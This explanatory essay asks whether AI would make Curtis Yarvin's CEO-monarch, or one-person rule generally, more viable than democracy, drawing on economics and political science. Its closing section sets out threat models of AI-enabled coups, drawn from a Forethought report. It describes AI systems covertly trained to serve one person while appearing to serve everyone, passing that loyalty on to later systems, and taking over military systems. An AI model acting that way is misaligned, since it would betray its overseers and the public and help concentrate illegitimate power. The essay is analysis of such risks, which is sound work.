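# Would AI make monarchical or CEO-style rule more viable than democracy?

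## Yarvin's proposal for a CEO-monarch and how AI came into it

Curtis Yarvin is an American software engineer and political writer who argues that democracies should give way to states run like companies, each under one chief executive with near-absolute authority. He began blogging in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, and for years the idea had only a small following online. By 2025, several members of the second Trump administration were avowed fans, as Muzainy Shahiefisally noted in the magazine Compact. Capable AI has since raised the question of whether it could let a single ruler do what kings and dictators could not. Critics worry that a ruler with such AI would be harder to resist or remove.

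Whether AI makes one-person rule more viable depends on whether "viable" means governing well or holding power. Governing well means producing growth, order and services, and correcting mistakes. Holding power means surviving coups, revolts and rivals, however well or badly the country is doing. Since a ruler with a loyal army can govern badly for decades and a competent ruler can quickly lose power, a technology that helps with one may not help with the other. Yarvin's proposal adds a further complication because he wants a state that nobody can overthrow but whose owners can easily fire its chief executive.

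### A state with shareholders

Yarvin calls the design neocameralism, after cameralism, the science of administration in the German states of the eighteenth century. His argument for it starts with what he thinks is wrong with dictatorship. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected the main passages, in which Yarvin says the twentieth-century dictator sits on top of "a pyramid of criminals", any of whom might want his job, and rules by terror because his hold on power is insecure. Yarvin groups democracy with fascism and communism because, he says, in all three, coalitions fight to capture the state and then reward their supporters out of its revenue.

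Yarvin's remedy is to make ownership of the state formal by turning the country into a joint-stock company that pays its profit to shareholders as dividends. He chose profit as the goal because he thought the people who supervise the ruler could agree on a number, but would split into factions if they had to decide what "responsible" government means. He also expected this goal to keep the state small, since owners who collect the surplus have a reason to stop departments from growing.

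The shareholders choose a board of directors, and the board appoints the CEO-monarch, who holds full executive authority until the board dismisses him. In theory, if he turns cruel or foolish, the shares lose value and the directors replace him. He might arrest the directors to prevent this, so Alexander suggests that they could live abroad, or that a cryptographic voting system could hide who they are.

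Residents have no vote. They are protected by the option to leave, because Yarvin imagined a "patchwork" of small states, with few barriers to the movement of people and capital, competing for residents as firms compete for customers. The economist Arnold Kling made the same point about private government in a 2009 Econlib post, using the example of a hotel. A Hilton has some monopoly power over a guest until the guest checks out, but the freedom to check out takes most of that power away. Kling thought proprietary government "works fine" with decent exit rights, though he admitted to being deliberately vague about "decent". Someone with a mortgage, a sick parent and no second language would find it much harder to leave than a hotel guest does, and a profit-seeking state could charge them more because of it.

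The last component is what Yarvin calls a cryptographic command chain, in which every government weapon, down to small arms, needs a valid code to fire. The CEO-monarch ordinarily commands the army, but in Alexander's reading the board holds a higher-level key that overrides his, so in a showdown only units loyal to the board would have working weapons. Without something like this, the ruler would have to keep buying his generals' goodwill, which is the corruption Yarvin set out to eliminate.

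### The argument over the locks

Yarvin defended this last component in September 2009, in the comments under Kling's post, against a reader named Devin Finbarr. Finbarr argued that a government is safe from its own army when each soldier assumes that the others will stay loyal to it. Game theorists use the term Schelling point for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Finbarr thought that democracy, for all its faults, had been a very successful Schelling point for armies, but that a company of investors might not be. A crowd could persuade the troops that the people were the rightful rulers, or one general could kill another to get at the state's revenue.

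Yarvin replied that this was why he wanted the locks: "In the 21st century, technology obviates loyalty." If the weapons respond only to the shareholders, the soldiers' beliefs hardly matter.

Finbarr listed several ways an army could get around the weapon locks. It could buy weapons without locks, or its research laboratory, which every army needs, might produce new weapons that were unlocked. Commanders could provoke a war, have the weapons unlocked for the fighting and then turn them on the state. Finbarr also objected that somebody would control the software linking the shareholders to the locks, and that some country would have to adopt the system first, while it still had bugs.

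Yarvin answered most of this by arguing that a conspiracy to get around the locks would be very hard to organize. Whether or not the CEO took part in a coup, he said, the locks would serve mainly as a deterrent, because everyone could see in advance that the renegades' heavy weapons would fail. He argued that an army could not quietly stockpile unlocked guns, since the first disloyal act would already commit the plotters to a coup. Finbarr proposed that the board, the CEO and the top commanders might all conspire to smuggle in crates of unlocked weapons. Yarvin replied that this would be almost impossible to coordinate, because it would require hundreds of people, if not thousands, and the first to expose the plot would earn more than any who kept quiet. The shareholders would only have to send valid keys to the loyal units, and a rebel army could hardly block a transmission by satellite.

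This reply works reasonably well for crates of rifles but is weaker elsewhere. Yarvin never said who would control the software, which is probably Finbarr's best question, because the locks shift the need for trust from many soldiers to the few people who write the code and handle the keys. The whistleblower argument also works only when a coup needs many willing people. It would fail against an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to do the work those people once did.

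Finbarr's other objection was about motive. Everyone in the chain of command, from the directors down, would know that the state was very profitable and that the profits were going to someone else. He thought no earlier form of government had put its managers so directly in conflict with its owners. He proposed instead to give 30 percent of the shares to soldiers and their families, 30 percent to citizens and 20 percent to charities, universities and similar institutions, and to trade only the remaining 20 percent publicly. Yarvin agreed to something close to this, but only as a transition. The recipients would be barred from selling for a period, which would secure their support while the regime became established. After that they could sell, and the shares would gradually pass to investors. He argued that shares that can never be sold turn into votes, and that the state would then become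 an oligarchy, something like the Venetian Republic. He also conceded a point that his later admirers tend to leave out: "Cryptography can preserve a stable regime, but not create one."

Shahiefisally thinks oligarchy arrives by the opposite route. Shares are property, so a magnate or conglomerate can buy a majority, replace the directors and rewrite the charter. Delaware law lets holders of a majority of the voting shares amend a company's charter, while British law requires 75 percent. An owner with enough shares could abolish the right to leave, and even if that right survived, it would be worth little if the attractive neighboring states refused immigrants. Yarvin therefore faces a dilemma, because making shares non-transferable turns them into votes, but letting people sell them may leave them with a single owner.

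Shahiefisally's other complaint is that company law requires an annual meeting at which shareholders elect directors. The CEO-monarch would then serve at the pleasure of an elected board, much as a prime minister depends on a parliament, and the state would hold elections more often than any democracy. This objection is easier to answer, because a sovereign company would write its own law and could dispense with annual meetings. But it would still have an electorate of some kind, and would still face the disputes that come with having one.

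### "Little monarchies"

Yarvin reached a much larger audience on January 18, 2025, when The New York Times published David Marchese's interview with him, *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening*. By then his argument had become simpler. He asked people to look around the room and notice how much of what they saw came from companies, which he called "little monarchies". One example was the laptop, made by Apple, which has one man in charge. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Yarvin adds that almost any Fortune 500 chief executive, picked at random, would run Washington much better than its present management does.

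Jamelle Bouie, a columnist at the same newspaper, replied four days later in *The Dubious History of America's Most Famous Monarchist*, which ZNetwork reprinted. Bouie wrote that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, was not a sovereign because a board could dismiss him, and that a laptop is the work of many people, not a single will. This is a stronger objection to the word "monarchy" than to neocameralism, which also has a board.

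The political scientist Daniel Drezner raised a deeper objection in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?*, which is that Yarvin counts only the successes. Drezner pointed out that most start-ups are gone within ten years, that chief executives regularly come close to wrecking established firms, and that public goods are harder to provide than private ones. If he is right about the failures, then the quality of laptops owes at least as much to the competition that bankrupts bad manufacturers as to the authority of their chief executives. Yarvin's patchwork of small competing states would at least imitate that competition, but a single chief executive over the whole United States would have the same authority without facing it.

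Alexander objects that companies do well without separated powers only because a larger state restrains their executives. Apple's chief executive cannot pocket the dividends, because the United States government would stop him. A head of state has no such authority above him, and separated powers exist to deal with that problem. Alexander says the younger Yarvin saw this and proposed the board and the weapon locks as his answer, but the Apple comparison leaves both out.

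Yarvin used Franklin Roosevelt as a historical example, telling Marchese that Roosevelt's first inaugural address essentially demanded absolute power from Congress and threatened to take it anyway, and that Roosevelt ended up with that much power. Bouie went back to the speech, which contains no threat to seize power. Roosevelt said that he would seek speedy action "within my constitutional authority", and that if Congress failed to act he would ask it for broad executive power to fight the emergency, as if against an invasion. Yarvin could still point to Roosevelt's unusual influence over Congress, but Roosevelt had to keep winning elections, which makes him an example of a strong executive whom voters could have dismissed. Taylor argued more generally in *Confused Democracy* that a prime minister with a legislative majority can act like a chief executive and still answer to voters.

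Alexander is most troubled by the distance between Yarvin's old design and the politics he now supports. On his early blog, Yarvin warned that a populist strongman who rose through elections would be a disaster, regularly citing Hitler, and told sympathizers to stay out of activism and party politics. His design required a ruler who owed his position to no coalition, a board that could remove him, and a patchwork of rival states. Yarvin later urged Donald Trump to take more power with none of this in place. Alexander drew up sixteen tests from the old posts, including shareholder control, a board able to fire the executive, and locked weapons, and gave the Trump administration a score of zero. He acknowledged that Yarvin might have explained his change of mind somewhere and that he had missed it.

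Yarvin's later remarks mostly support Alexander's view. He complained that Trump's second term did too little and dismissed it as a "vibes coup", Kofman reported in *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* (2025). In February 2026 he discussed Rupert Lowe, a British politician of the nationalist right, with the podcaster Peter McCormack (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). McCormack said that Lowe, as the CEO, needed to build his board. Yarvin replied that Parliament should not even be the board; it should be "a rubber stamp". He named no other body that could remove Lowe.

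That matters for the argument that the economist Glen Weyl, who works on digital democracy, made against Yarvin in a live debate in New York on September 4, 2025. According to the organizer's account, Open to Debate's *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?* (2025), Weyl argued that putting power under one leader undermines the core values of the American system, and that history is full of autocrats whose unchecked power led to disastrous decisions. His side held that American democracy is messy and should be improved. In 2009, Yarvin had an answer to the historical argument, since directors with money at stake would check his ruler. A CEO dictator without such directors would have the unchecked power Weyl described.

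### What Yarvin says about AI

None of the arguments so far depends on AI. Neocameralism is more than a decade older than ChatGPT, and its locks rely on cryptography, which doesn't require AI. When Yarvin discusses AI, as he did at length with McCormack, he makes two main points, neither of which is that AI would make a monarch wise.

The first is about work. Yarvin compares AI to oil. In a country that strikes oil, oil money makes it easier to buy goods abroad than to produce them at home, and demand for workers collapses because, as he puts it, about six people can produce the whole national income. Everyone else has to live by political pressure because they can do nothing useful enough for others to pay for. He expects AI to do the same to graphic designers, translators, lawyers and accountants, and says others made the comparison before him.

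Yarvin wants the state to create demand for labor, as a game designer adds monsters to give players something to do. It would ban old machines but not new ones. Customs officers would treat factory-made shoes from Vietnam like cocaine, so that British cobblers had work. A handmade shirt might cost $200. Yarvin says markets would never create this demand on their own, and he looks to Cromwell and the Tudors as rulers who took full responsibility for how their people lived.

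This argument supports a very interventionist state, but not obviously an unelected one, since elected governments have banned imports and subsidized jobs many times. It also fits badly with neocameralism, in which a profit-seeking owner has reason to treat residents well while their work earns him money. If AI earns the money instead, a shareholder in London or Singapore has no financial reason to care whether residents have work.

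Yarvin's second point is about how a new administration should take over a government. He told McCormack it should find the services people depend on, which he said account for 5 to 10 percent of staff, keep those running and cut everything else at once. It would then copy the agencies' servers and give every file and email to a much smaller team of outsiders, who would run the organization in place of the old staff. He drew this lesson from DOGE, the cost-cutting office of Trump's second term, whose young engineers had shown how much people can do by controlling the computers, even without much help from AI. On this view, better AI makes the old civil service easier to replace.

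If that worked, it would speed up a change of regime, but the new ruler would still have to work out what to do next. It would also work as well for an elected government as for a monarch. Yarvin's example was a party that wins a majority in the British Parliament, whose legal powers have no limit. He was also fairly restrained in his claims about the technology. At his software company, he still has to guide Claude, Anthropic's AI model, closely when the problem is new, and he thought progress might well level off.

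The broadest link between AI and Yarvin's proposal comes from The Peter McCormack Show's summary of its conversation with him, *Can Democracy Survive AI and Debt?* (2026). According to the summary, he argues that modern democracies may lack clear sovereignty, and that technological acceleration and public debt are exposing the weakness. On that account, AI makes his existing complaint more urgent, but his case for a CEO-monarch would be no stronger or weaker if AI stopped improving.

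### His allies want different things

The journalist Max Read doubts the common view that Yarvin's ideas guide a Silicon Valley movement. In *Is Curtis Yarvin influential*, he suspects that Thiel already had the will to power and that Yarvin supplies intellectual cover for it. The thinkers whom commentators group with Yarvin as a single movement disagree about what technology will do to government, and only some of them want a monarch.

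Nick Land, a British philosopher, took up Yarvin's ideas in the early 2010s under the name "the Dark Enlightenment". He is best known for accelerationism, which a host on the Capitalisn't episode *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* summarized as speeding everything up and not minding if it all breaks. In Land's version, technology and capital form a single process that eventually leaves human politics behind. Nobody would be in charge of that future, so a CEO-monarch would have no lasting place in it.

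Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, wrote in a 2009 essay that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He looked for ways to escape politics altogether, in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea, whereas Yarvin was redesigning the state. *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), his conversation with Douthat on Interesting Times, was mostly about stagnation. Thiel thinks innovation has been disappointing for decades, and he criticized AI along with longevity science and space travel. He also feared that dread of new technology would push people into accepting a world government, which is a very different position from wanting a stronger ruler.

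Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has made the proposal closest to Yarvin's patchwork. In his 2022 book *The Network State*, a founder gathers a community online, its members pool money to buy land in scattered places, and the community eventually seeks recognition from existing states. The founder has a good deal of authority, as in a start-up, but only over people who chose to join, whereas Yarvin's CEO-monarch would take over a country and its existing residents.

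Thiel, who is part of Yarvin's circle, has warned that AI favors central rule. In 2018 he said that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. He meant that cryptocurrency decentralizes control, while AI gives an advantage to whoever holds the most data, and that a government with enough data might succeed at the central planning that the Soviet Union failed at.

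## Arguments about knowledge: whether AI could inform a single ruler well enough

Thiel's remark about Soviet planning revives a dispute among economists known as the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that where the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells factories or machines, so they have no prices. Without prices, he said, a planner cannot tell a good use of steel from a wasteful one. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 reply, known as the knowledge problem, was that no board could have that information, because the relevant facts "are never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind".

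Hayek had in mind facts such as which truck on a particular route is half-empty, or where there is surplus stock that could get a town through a shortage. Such facts change quickly, and some of what people know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but cannot easily put it into words. Markets still work because nobody has to collect all this knowledge. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives the example of car batteries in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). The battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how it is mined, and the carmaker needs to know only what the battery costs.

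Hayek was arguing against central planning, so a monarch who leaves prices alone avoids much of the problem he described. But every government has to decide where to put a hospital and judge whether its army is ready to fight, and market prices can't settle either question. For those decisions, a ruler depends on what the people below him know and are willing to tell him.

### Harari's reversal

In a well-known essay, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (The Atlantic, 2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could remove a disadvantage of dictatorships. In a passage that Democracy Digest reprinted, he says that democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were far better at processing information. Dictatorships concentrated information and decisions in one place, where nobody could process the information fast enough. AI could process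 it, and machine-learning systems generally improve with more data, so Harari thought that concentrating information might become an advantage. For example, a government that could order all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would have an edge in medical research over countries that keep such records private.

This answers Hayek's point about the limits of a single mind, but it doesn't help with knowledge that is never recorded or with records that are false.

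Harari added a serious qualification in his 2024 book *Nexus* and in later interviews. A dictator who lets algorithms interpret the country for him may come to depend on systems he cannot check. In one conversation, Harari said that algorithms could take over an authoritarian regime far more easily than a democracy, once the people at the top trust them enough. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he explained that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. The same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. If a model misjudges the harvest in a country without independent newspapers or a legislature, the ruler may have nobody to tell him.

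### Who should own the ovens

Harari described the shift in general terms. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig modeled it in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), starting with a business rather than a state. A headquarters works with two local managers, who might run cafés. Each party puts effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and each one's share depends partly on what they could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens could earn something alone, so she has more reason to learn the local tastes. If she cannot pass that knowledge on, the business as a whole does better when she owns the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership.

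Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI turns her know-how into data that headquarters can own. Headquarters can now own both the ovens and the knowledge, and the gain from running the cafés jointly may outweigh the loss of her incentive. In the model, the coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on her effort. The autonomy parameter, α, is the share of that return, before any gain from joint direction, that she could get on her own. With two managers, central ownership is certainly better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For example, if she could get a fifth of the return alone, a gain of more than 60 percent from joint direction would be enough. Central ownership might still be better with a smaller gain.

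AI also raises the number of outlets that headquarters can process. If headquarters can process K of N outlets, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With a hundred outlets and α still at one fifth, a headquarters that can process ten outlets needs a multiplier above 12, which is hard to imagine, while one that can process all hundred needs only a little over 1.2.

The evidence they cite comes mainly from business. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent now. This evidence is consistent with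 the model, but much of it predates modern AI, and retail concentration surely has other causes.

Applying the café example to countries requires some large assumptions. In the model, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together and then share the surplus, whereas a ruler can take things without agreement. Nobody in the model falsifies information either, so the managers' knowledge reaches headquarters intact. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list several forces that work against centralization. AI may handle common cases well but rare ones badly, some decisions must be made faster than a signal can travel, and people may insist on human judges or pilots. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they warn that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power.

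Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI could instead decentralize control. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the chapter, he points out that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge portable, a café manager could take it and set up independently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but still expect coordination to favor the center where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb replies that they give no specific reason why only a few people or organizations would continue to control powerful AI. He also has "quibbles" with extending their model to command economies. He seems right that the model alone cannot show whether AI would centralize or decentralize control, since that depends on where the valuable knowledge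 starts out and who gets the AI.

### Twelve million goods

With perfect information, a ruler who wanted to plan everything would still have to calculate the plan. In his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi examined linear programming as a way to do this, a method which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. The planner gives every good a weight, lists the available resources and the ways of turning them into goods, and looks for the feasible plan with the highest weighted total. According to the best general guarantee Shalizi could cite, the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as the number of goods to the power 3.5.

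The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Raising 12 million to the power 3.5 gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of a leading scientific supercomputer, would take about 70 days. A large AI cluster running at 10²⁰ would take about 17 hours, although such clusters reach that speed only with arithmetic too imprecise for most planning software. These figures are illustrative, because the formula describes difficult cases, leaves out constant factors and is a poor guide to any particular problem. Shalizi reported that commercial software could already solve problems with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine.

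So 12 million goods are manageable. But a plan must also track where goods are, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the work grows by a factor of about 30 billion. Even if the desktop machine had needed only one second for the smaller problem, it would need about a thousand years for the larger one. A supercomputer ten million times faster could cut that to about an hour, if the work divided neatly among its processors. If the plan also has to distinguish goods by date, and there are a million times as many variables as in the original problem instead of a thousand times, the same supercomputer would need about three million years.

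These calculations alone are not enough to make the case against planning, because computing has improved so quickly. The optimization expert Martin Grötschel found that one benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, thanks to better machines and algorithms. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), his reply to critics, Shalizi agreed that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". But he doubted that many processors could easily share the work, because economic problems lack the convenient structure of many engineering problems. A planner could make the work easier to divide by splitting the economy into pieces and ignoring some of the links between them. Shalizi observed that each processor would then start to look very much like a firm, and the planner would have recreated something close to a market.

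Critics also pointed Shalizi to the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who had described a much faster method. Shalizi answered that the method in Cockshott's 1990 paper only adds up the resources a plan requires after somebody has decided what to make and how to make it, and that those decisions are the hard part.

Factory managers have reasons to lie about what they have and what they can produce. Faster computing doesn't solve this problem, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical way to deal with it. The calculation also can't include tacit knowledge until a person or an AI system has turned it into numbers. Somebody must also choose its weights, by deciding how many towels are worth one more diaper, and likewise for every other good in every place.

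Shalizi argues that a dictator could not simply settle the weights by decree, because he is one human being and has no real preferences about most of the millions of items. He would have to delegate, and his planners would then have to guess. A company avoids this problem by comparing everything by profit, and neocameralism would do the same. A CEO-monarch could learn from profit what his shareholders want, but profit would reflect what residents want only as far as they could pay or leave.

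### What happens when people are afraid to report bad news

*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, gives a central role to lying, which Shalizi mentioned only briefly. It treats governments as systems that act, find out what happened and adjust. In a democracy, voters, opposition parties and reporters supply much of the feedback. An autocrat restricts all three to maintain stability and then has trouble finding out what is going on.

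Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can worsen the problem that people who fear punishment hide bad news. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. When a new illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

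A model trained on such reports would wrongly indicate that all was well. It would also reflect the ruler's assumptions, because his officials choose its goals and interpret its results. If the police train a model on arrest records to find dissidents, it will pick out the kinds of people they already suspect. The police will arrest more of them, and the new records will appear to confirm the model's predictions. Officials then base policy on the model, and without a free press or competitive elections to expose the error, it may go unnoticed until it causes unrest.

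*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, suggests why the first link may grow stronger over time. In its model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes the consequences worse for him if he ever loses power. He therefore starts choosing subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Such a ruler's AI would be getting its information from increasingly incompetent officials.

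Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to harm democracies too, by increasing disinformation and possibly deepening polarization. It can also turn old prejudices into confident predictions, as Amazon found when a recruiting system trained on human recruiters' judgments marked down women's résumés. But in a democracy, people who suspect that a hiring system is biased can protest in public, with some chance of redress. Farrell and colleagues also doubt that algorithms can control minds on a large scale, citing research suggesting that YouTube leads people to extreme videos mainly when they are already looking for them. Their case for democracy still depends on elections and the press working reasonably well, and disinformation damages both.

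The first step of this argument is the weakest, because a modern ruler can sometimes get information without asking anyone. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, Walmart's headquarters learns which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream from its tills, which record sales whether or not the store manager is honest. Satellites, electricity meters and payment systems also produce records that do not depend on what officials report. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. Satellite images of the fields might well have exposed the false figures. A capable model could also compare many such records and flag a province whose figures did not fit.

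This reply works well where the ruler wants to know something physical, such as how much grain there is, but less well where officials can change the thing he measures. During China's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. A sensor would have recorded the move accurately, since it really took place. Walmart can learn a good deal from sales records because its customers can shop elsewhere, but sales of the only shoes in a state shop reveal little about what people would prefer to wear. Records of behavior are least useful for judging whether people accept the government, because a repressive state punishes the behavior that would reveal the answer.

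### Carrying out orders

The arguments so far concern information going up to the ruler. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 paper that Farrell introduced in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell and Shalizi also consider orders going down. They object to the idea that a bureaucracy exists to transmit the leader's wishes and that its main fault is distorting them. Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expressed that idea in March 2025. He wrote that a chief executive's commands get distorted at each level of management, but that executives would soon be able to say "jump" and have up to millions of AI agents ask how high. He linked this to the theory that a president should fully control the executive branch.

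Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time on conflicts that orders from the top leave unresolved. The Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency, was supposed both to stimulate the economy and to give immediate help to the unemployed. Those aims sometimes required different projects, and officials had no common unit for comparing them. Officials at every level dealt with such conflicts by bargaining with one another and revising their aims as they learned more. An optimizing program cannot resolve these conflicts until someone specifies how much of one aim to give up for the other. A language model can give an answer, but Farrell and Shalizi see no general way to measure whether it is good. The same is arguably true of a human official's answer, so their objection shows that the choice is political more than it shows that a machine would choose badly.

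Farrell and Shalizi also expect that if party leaders in Beijing judged provincial officials by AI-written summaries, those officials would start writing documents to get favorable summaries. They accept that the leaders might still be better off, and they see benefits in the technology. A language model could connect the contents of a filing cabinet in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida, which would ease Hayek's problem inside the government. It could also translate between the vocabularies of different armed services.

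The main worry is that a statistical model may apply the usual category to an unusual case with too much confidence, whereas a human official may learn from the case that the rule needs changing. Better models could weaken that argument, but even the most capable model would not remove the conflicts between aims.

Farrell also distinguishes between two groups of reformers who can sound alike. One wants AI to make officials obey the people at the top, while the other wants to give officials more freedom to respond to the public and correct their superiors' mistakes. A CEO-monarch would presumably prefer the first approach, and would lose officials who could have told him that an order made no sense in their districts.

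## Arguments about power: whether AI would let rulers do without public support

Even a badly informed ruler can last for decades if enough people keep obeying him. He cannot guard a palace, collect taxes and run power stations by himself, so he needs soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Capable AI might do the work of the people who could refuse, and it might also generate the money that rulers now get by taxing them.

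### If the money no longer comes from workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments look after ordinary people because people bring in money by working and paying taxes, and because they can threaten a leader's position by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine predict that AI able to do nearly all work will remove the first reason and weaken the second. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies.

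Like Yarvin, Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, but they focus on the government's motives. Better schools add little to an oil state's income, and people without money find it hard to make demands. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil eventually runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to train people for other industries, and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks.

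A hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies. It spends $10 billion a year on schools, which raise wages enough to bring in an extra $12 billion in tax, so a ruler who cared only about revenue would keep them open. Then AI takes over most jobs. Wage taxes fall to $20 billion, but company taxes rise to $180 billion, doubling total revenue. The schools still cost $10 billion but now bring in only about $3 billion, so the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them, even though it can afford them more easily than before. Workers also lose bargaining power, because a month without wage taxes would now cost the government less than 1 percent of its yearly income, down from almost 7 percent.

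A government that doesn't need its people for revenue may have other reasons to treat them well. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and that few countries are so lucky. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly democratic ones did not. This is a large concession, since the United States, where much of the AI revenue may arise, was a democracy long before it had AI. It also weakens their proposed warning sign, that state revenue will start to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Because the sign is present in both Norway and Congo, it is little help in predicting how a government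 will treat its people.

Autocracies also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, argue that some oil states are generous partly because their rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI would still have this fear, because they could use good surveillance to spot plots early and cheap autonomous drones to defeat an uprising.

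Economists and political scientists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil has harmed democracy since the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether the state or private firms collect the income from AI.

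People who lose their jobs can still vote. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has warned of "jobless prosperity", in which heavy job losses during a boom set off a populist backlash against AI. The public would still have some power in that case. Drago and Laine's best reply is that a government that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind a rival state that spends the money on more AI, so even well-meaning leaders would feel pressure to cut that support. Elections can slow this effect without removing the incentive. The theory is more convincing for countries without elections, which suggests that AI would help existing autocrats more than it would turn democracies into autocracies.

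Workers' share of American income has fallen, as the theory would suggest. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). This alone does not confirm the theory, because the share had been drifting down for decades before capable AI, for reasons economists still dispute. Total pay can also grow while its share shrinks. Drago and Laine's prediction is about where the government gets its revenue and how it treats people who earn less, which this figure does not measure.

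### Taking a state without an army of supporters

A ruler who no longer needed taxpayers would still need soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar address this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They say mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which is much the same point Finbarr made to Yarvin in 2009. Robot soldiers might not have that loyalty or expect it of each other.

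This could happen openly. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask for military AI that follows his orders, and in the rush of a crisis nobody may decide what it should do if an order is illegal. It could also happen in secret, if someone at an AI company trained its systems to serve him while appearing to serve everyone, and those systems passed that loyalty on to later systems they helped build. Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. If a few officials or executives had far more capable AI than anyone else, they could plan better than their opponents, take over other people's military systems or build their own forces before anyone reacted.

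In one scenario without robots, an elected leader uses exclusive access to AI advisers to win elections, prosecute his opponents selectively and weaken the courts until he can dismiss the legislature. A military coup would not require a fully automated army either, because plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

Autocrats would face these dangers too, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. A CEO-monarch who bought his army's AI from one company would depend on that supplier instead of on many generals, and his cryptographic command chain would not protect him if the supplier had corrupted the systems that checked the codes. Once someone had won control of the AI, though, he might be very hard to remove. He could replace the allies who had helped him, strikes would achieve little, and AI could go on pursuing his goals after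 his death. AI may therefore make an autocrat less secure while several people compete to control it, but much more secure if one of them succeeds.

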